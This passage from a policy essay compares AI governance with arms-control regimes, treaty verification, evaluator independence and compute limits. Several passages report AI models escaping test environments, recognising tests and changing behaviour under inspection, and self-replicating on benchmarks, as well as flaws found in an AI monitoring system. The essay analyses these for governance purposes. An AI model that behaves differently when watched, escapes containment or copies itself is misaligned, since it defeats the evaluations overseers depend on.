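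Accenture, Anthropic's other evaluator, shows how hard independence can be. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Choosing Accenture is also difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's own position that evaluators should not depend on the company financially.

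OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, after the Hugging Face attack. Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the repairs. The pilot is the closest AI has come to managed access, and it shows that inspectors can find problems even on a short, restricted visit.

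In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November provide less. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developer. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

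The restriction on interviews matters most. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees reveal unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but judges that it falls short of Altman's pledge, and the published terms support his judgment. In Iraq and the Soviet Union, insiders revealed weapons programmes that official records concealed. An employee who has to go through the company first is less likely to reveal anything comparable.

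Illinois is the first American state to require annual outside audits of AI developers. The requirement, which Governor JB Pritzker signed into law on 6 July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois audits begin in 2028.

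Two summaries of the law differ on whether the state will receive full reports. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes full reports for the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and redacted summaries for the public. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes summarised and redacted reports for both officials and the public. If Hunton is right, officials would have to judge a company using reports it had already edited.

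The attorney general can seek up to $3 million for each violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. That is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The objection is fair, because chemical inspectors have lists and quantities to check against, while the Illinois auditor will check whether a developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself. A company that promises little could therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

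Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on any of these audits. China and the United States both belong to the OPCW, and neither government chooses which of its plants the organisation's inspectors visit. To rely on a METR report on Anthropic, Chinese officials would have to trust an American nonprofit that the company had selected. American officials would have no more reason to trust a Chinese developer's report on itself.

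## What the regimes share, where they differ and what carries over to AI

An auditor chosen by an American company would not reassure the Chinese government, but an AI agreement could borrow other arrangements from the older regimes. The table compares those regimes on five questions, with AI at the end of 2026 in the last column.

| Question | Human rights covenants | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US–Russian arms limits | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Advanced AI |
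|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is ruled out? | Abuses such as torture and unfair trials | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all but five states | Weapons above an agreed number | Any microbe or toxin held for a hostile purpose | Any toxic chemical held for a hostile purpose | Nothing worldwide; proposals would limit compute or forbid certain uses |
| Who is bound? | States | States | Two states | States, which must outlaw the weapons at home | States, which must regulate their companies | Companies, under some national and EU laws |
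| How does anyone know? | Reports, complaints, campaigners | Accounts, cameras, inspectors | Satellites, data exchanges, visits | Annual reports that nobody checks | Declarations and inspectors | Company reports and evaluators the companies choose |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism; court judgments in some regions | Referral to the Security Council, where five states have a veto | The other side may stop complying | A complaint to the Security Council | Loss of rights; referral to the Security Council | Fines or loss of a market under some laws; no worldwide penalty |
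| What do parties gain? | Reputation, and a standard their citizens can use | Civilian technology and assurance about neighbours | Assurance about a rival | A rival's promise, which they cannot check | Assurance, and trade in chemicals | Undecided: chips, a share of the benefits, or assurance about a rival |

All five regimes bind states and reach companies only through national law, so a company may be able to avoid the rules by moving. Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* describes a developer that does forbidden work in a lenient country and then profits from it in a strict one. Pearce suggests studying the International Criminal Court, which enforces international law against persons rather than states. The Court acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to, and an AI body could likewise leave a company to its home government unless that government failed to act. But the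 Court tries individuals, not companies, and neither the United States nor China has joined it. A rule on market access, like the one in the EU AI Act, would do more to close the loophole Pearce describes, since the strict country could refuse to let the company sell there.

The regimes also have no police to enforce them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity, which worked tolerably well for missiles but hardly at all for human rights. Whether it would work for AI depends on what governments fear. If the US government fears that a secret Chinese training run will give China an advantage, it can restore the balance with a run of its own. But a second run adds to the danger if the fear is that a very capable system will escape human control.

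### What the arms-control databases show

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 specialists and students spent two days working on it to look for lessons for governing AI.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, someone other than the reporting state has a right to check. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. At the third, parties can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest group, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40% of the total.

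A heading in their article wrongly describes this as 40% of all regulated "weapons". The figure counts agreements, so a limit on a few gunboats counts as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An agreement without formal oversight can also be easy to check. In 1817 Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, where anyone on shore could count them. The figure doesn't measure compliance, so it can't show that unsupervised agreements fail more often than others, but it does show that governments often accept limits without formal oversight. An AI treaty with no verification would therefore be normal, and negotiators who want inspectors will probably have to fight for them.

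Wan and colleagues also found that governments made 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. They conclude that verification needs mutual trust when both sides feel vulnerable. The decline is real, but counting new treaties exaggerates it, because most countries that now accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol brought it into force after 2000. Trust also seems the wrong word for the INF Treaty, because both governments accepted inspection out of distrust.

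The other analysis, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It counts each mechanism, such as a type of inspection, separately, so one treaty can contribute several.

| Finding | Treaties between two states | Treaties among many states |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 95% of mechanisms | Not given |
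| An international body inspects | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and sensors | 10 | 0 |
| Bans on hiding things from them | 7 | 0 |

If every mechanism falls into one of the two columns, these percentages can only mean 58 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in the others. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties therefore did not use international inspectors. The two-party figures also mostly reflect the practice of Washington and Moscow, which made most of the verified two-party treaties. In 1991, Argentina and Brazil instead set up a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear plants. The United States and China could copy that arrangement without waiting for a worldwide body.

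Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send data continuously, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They propose a new AI inspectorate that would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the data would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This is a good answer to the weakness of the chemical treaty, whose members have apparently never demanded a challenge inspection. But governments would have to let an outside body see continuous data on their power grids and cloud companies, and agree beforehand on what counted as an anomaly, because a threshold set too low would lead to frequent inspections of innocent data centres.

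An AI inspectorate would also have trouble hiring and keeping staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most capable AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service, which forces experienced people out. With the same pay and the same limit, an AI inspectorate would lose the people it trained to the companies it was inspecting.

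### Where AI falls on Vaynman and Volpe's two scales

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why governments have limited some dual-use technologies and failed with others. They rate each technology on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions develop separately, where their owners put them, and how quickly one can become the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and how cheaply they can add new uses.

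A technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely used across the military and the civilian economy. Inspectors would have to look closely to detect cheating, which would expose too many unrelated military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies in 29 episodes, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles, and put five episodes in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Governments reached arms-control agreements in almost none of these five. Vaynman and Volpe name one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

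| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Usually | For few purposes | Numerical limits |
| Nuclear material | Often not, since one plant can make fuel or bomb material | For few purposes | A treaty with close inspection |
| Chemicals | Often not | Narrowly by armies, very widely by industry | Inspection that protects trade secrets |
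| Biotechnology | No | Widely | A ban without inspection |
| AI in general | No | Widely, and increasingly so | No treaty limit |

A technology's position on these scales can change. In 1964, American and Soviet talks on freezing missiles failed partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads, while missiles were going into silos. American intelligence could then tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the 1972 freeze. The two explanations are compatible, because satellite photographs are more useful when the two kinds of rocket look different.

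By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Once spacecraft could meet and dock in orbit, the same craft could repair a satellite or destroy it. During the first round, Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies their theory, concludes that arms control for AI "in general" is unlikely to succeed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI worst on every one, calling it "unobservable" and its barriers to entry "low". Those two ratings are fair for someone altering an open model in an office, but wrong for the largest training runs, which need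 tens of thousands of chips and a power supply that satellites and utilities can detect.

The theory is also less certain for AI than for missiles. Vaynman and Volpe left out production methods and technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. They explain that including these would have made the theory look better supported than it is, because governments had little reason to limit them. They also describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, so much of it resembles what they left out. Their forecast is a reasonable extension of the evidence, but the 24 cases don't test it directly.

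### A technology that people use for everything

The two scales measure what inspectors would need to see and what governments would have to reveal, but not what countries would lose by accepting a limit. For a general-purpose technology, that loss may be the greater obstacle. The nuclear treaty let most countries give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power stations, and the chemical weapons treaty barely reduced the chemical industry's sales. A limit on how capable AI may become can't separate harmful uses from useful ones in this way, because the model a government gives up for safety is also the one its hospitals, software companies and armed forces wanted.

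No regime in the table limits a general-purpose technology as a whole. The chemical weapons treaty comes closest, since chemical products go into nearly everything, but it bans only their hostile use. People who want an AI treaty usually propose a narrower rule too, either a limit on the largest training runs or a ban on particular uses.

A limit on training runs makes violations easier to detect. If the limit covers both military and civilian runs, inspectors don't have to tell them apart, and they can estimate a run's size from the chips and electricity it uses. This moves AI out of the dead zone and closer to warships, which navies use for many purposes but which rivals can recognise and count. Governments limited warships in the 1920s without inspectors. Inspecting a data centre could still expose secrets, because it may also serve banks and intelligence agencies, but inspectors need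 to see much less if they only measure the size of a run.

This advantage may not last if better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model. Something similar happened with satellites, which were easy to tell apart in 1967, when governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but hard to tell apart a decade later. That treaty is still in force, but governments have added no further ban on weapons in space. A treaty on large training runs could likewise be useful while it lasts but hard to broaden.

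States would give up much less under a ban on one use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, than under broader limits. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest regulating what states do with technologies in the dead zone and watching for the effects. But a ban on one use is at least as hard to verify in advance. To check that no AI system can launch a missile, an inspector would have to examine the software of a nuclear command system, which is among the things a government would be least willing to show a rival.

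Under a ban on particular uses of AI, governments would mostly learn of a violation when it happened, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge. That is tolerable for a cyberattack on a port, because the victim can repair the damage and respond. Detection that late would be useless against irreversible harm. Such a ban therefore suits harms that countries can survive, but the largest risks still require some control over which systems exist.

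### How long treaties take

The years in this table run from the first serious proposal, or the start of talks, to the date the agreement took effect.

| Agreement | Proposal or first talks | Opened for signature | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 | 3 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 6 |
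| INF Treaty | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | 7 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 12 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 17 |
| Human rights covenants | 1947 | 1966 | 1976 | 29 |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI | 2022 | 2024 | Not yet | 4 so far |

Different starting dates would change some of these figures by several years, but not the overall pattern. New START was quick because it had only two parties, and they could adapt definitions and inspection rules from an earlier treaty. The United States and China have no earlier treaty to adapt.

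The cluster munitions treaty was negotiated quickly because its supporters went ahead without the countries that objected. Wan and colleagues describe how a group of governments gave up on a UN forum that decides by consensus and began separate talks, the Oslo Process. Participants committed to the goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed decisions by vote and included campaign groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 states that signed the treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

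Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have stayed in the consensus forum. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation dates the debate to a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. At a meeting in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The meeting ended with a promise to spend two more years on a possible accord, which may or may not be binding. The ambassador of Brazil, one of seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

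Delay matters more for AI than for missiles, because a numerical limit can become obsolete before the treaty takes effect. If negotiators settle on a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of talks, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, then eight months later developers could reach the same capability with half that compute.

| Years until the treaty takes effect | Fall in the compute needed | Run that now does the work of 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips needed for 100 days |
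|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,600 |
| 6 | 512-fold | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | About 57 |
| 12 | 262,000-fold | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Fewer than 1 |

The trend is unlikely to continue unchanged for twelve years, so the last row mainly shows how poorly a fixed limit would work over such a period. At New START's speed, the limit would need correcting but would still cover large projects, whereas at the Biological Weapons Convention's speed it would cover almost nothing that mattered.

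Negotiators can partly avoid this by putting the numbers in an annex that members can change without ratifying a new treaty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has such a procedure. If its members can't reach consensus on faster cuts in a chemical already covered, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing members can impose them on everyone. The change normally takes effect about six months after members receive formal notice. An AI treaty would need a procedure at least as fast. The United States and China would both have to accept that other countries might outvote them, or agree that the two of them could adjust the limits together.

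### A system that may act against its operator

All the regimes in the table rest on the assumption that violations are deliberate. Someone has to enrich the uranium or move the warhead off its missile. The 2026 escapes from test environments did not fit this assumption, because the companies had neither ordered nor wanted them. A government could therefore honestly declare that its developers were complying and be wrong.

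The closest precedents are accidents, such as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. They suggest that an AI treaty should forbid hostile acts and also require developers to contain their systems, test them and report failures. Governments already accept similar duties for nuclear power stations and dangerous laboratories. But AI models, unlike bacteria, may behave differently when they are inspected. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy, and notes that models can adjust their behaviour when they do. A clean test result might therefore show only how a model behaves during tests.

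Rost notes that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to design one, whereas an evaluator may need to be nearly as capable as a model to find out what it can do. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous skill but can't prove that it lacks one. Baker had pointed out in 2023 that nuclear verification offers no precedent for detecting violations through limited access to source code or AI models. Counting chips avoids these difficulties, since a rack of processors has no hidden abilities, but it doesn't show whether a permitted model is safe.

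*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments agree to deploy only agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. An agent ordered to attack a rival's power grid would refuse if the treaty forbade it. This could make governments' promises more credible, because they could not break the treaty simply by ordering their agents to do so. The proposal does not address agents deployed by private companies, the kind responsible for the July attack.

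The proposal also requires someone to show that an agent reliably obeys the treaty in situations nobody has tested, since a rival could not depend on it otherwise. It is doubtful that anyone can show this. If developers could, they could probably also show that the agent obeys its operator, and the problem of systems acting on their own would be much smaller. Each government would also need evidence that the other was running the approved model and had not secretly kept another for different work.

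### Ways of combining the models

A framework convention is a treaty that begins with general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most practical form for AI, because governments could join before they agreed on everything and wait for better evidence before settling technical rules. Without such a convention, Villalobos and Maas expect rival treaties, perhaps one among the United States and its allies on model safety and another, led by China, on sharing AI's benefits.

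Protocols to a framework convention can be slow to arrive. The climate convention took effect in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The first protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity took effect ten years after the convention, and another took effect after 21 years. The ozone convention is the exception, since the Montreal Protocol came into force four months after it. But a few companies made most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they were developing substitutes. The most capable AI also comes from a few companies, but they have no substitute for it to sell.

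To reduce the delay, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention. It would set detailed duties and verification wherever states already agree, name the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make some of the benefits of AI conditional on compliance. The strongest objection, which they take from the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, is that governments choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked. The deadlock then returns when they negotiate the protocols. Detailed duties on agreed points would help only if those points included something important. One of their examples is a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, but companies now advertise systems close to these.

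Framework conventions also suit some duties better than others. Villalobos and Maas explain that such conventions create obligations that each state must meet whatever the others do. That works for testing models or reporting incidents, which benefit a country even if others do neither. But neither the United States nor China would keep to a limit on capability for long if the other did not. The two would probably need a separate reciprocal agreement, which a wider convention could later adopt.

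Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, propose a milder version under the UN. They want a single "roadmap" with six annexes, including a common way to test the most capable models and a system for sharing computing power. They point out that 118 countries are outside existing international AI initiatives, so a UN process would at least include them. However, the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, and the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. Most of the annexes are guidelines, declarations or options for later discussion. Agreement on them would be a useful start on testing standards, but none would restrict what a developer may build.

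Other campaigners would start with prohibitions. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at several AI companies, called for "clear and verifiable red lines" with strong enforcement by the end of 2026, as reported in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The statement did not define the lines, but InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025) lists examples that accompanied it. They include bans on mass surveillance, on giving AI the power to launch nuclear weapons, and on systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human approval, as well as a requirement that people be able to immediately shut down any system they lose meaningful control over.

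Red lines, which Volker Türk has also called for, are appealing because governments can agree on what they fear without agreeing on what AI is for. But governments agree most easily to red lines when nobody checks whether they comply. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states endorsed a rule against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, and governments have continued to use AI to monitor people.

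Lines that inspectors could check need much more precise wording. Rost reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found models succeeding at self-replication in more than 60% of benchmark tasks, although replication outside a test remains unlikely. A ban on systems "capable" of copying themselves might already cover models on sale, while a ban on actual copying would apply only after a system had escaped. Governments would have to choose a test and a threshold score, which would give developers a reason to train models to score just below it. A better line would forbid something the developer does, such as running a highly capable model without agreed containment. Inspectors can check containment, and the rule would apply before any harm occurred.

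The remaining option is to adopt a declaration first and binding treaties later, as happened with human rights. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a "principles-based" framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A declaration could be ready much sooner than a treaty and give courts and campaigners something to cite in the meantime.

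Even a non-binding text can fail to win over the most important countries. In February 2026, only 35 of more than 80 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed non-binding principles for military AI, and the United States and China both refused, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which cites Reuters. Officials attributed this to a fear that countries that restrain themselves may fall behind rivals that don't. If the United States and China abstained on an AI declaration, as the Soviet Union did on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, it would leave out most of the companies it was meant to guide.

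Wan and colleagues want willing governments to go ahead anyway, as they did in Oslo, and count on the new standard spreading. This is a sensible plan for autonomous weapons, since many armies could buy or build them and the members' own restraint would reduce their number. It would do less about the largest training runs, because most of the willing countries have none to give up. But if enough of these countries barred models whose developers refused inspection, American and Chinese companies would have to cooperate or lose customers there, even if their own governments hadn't signed.
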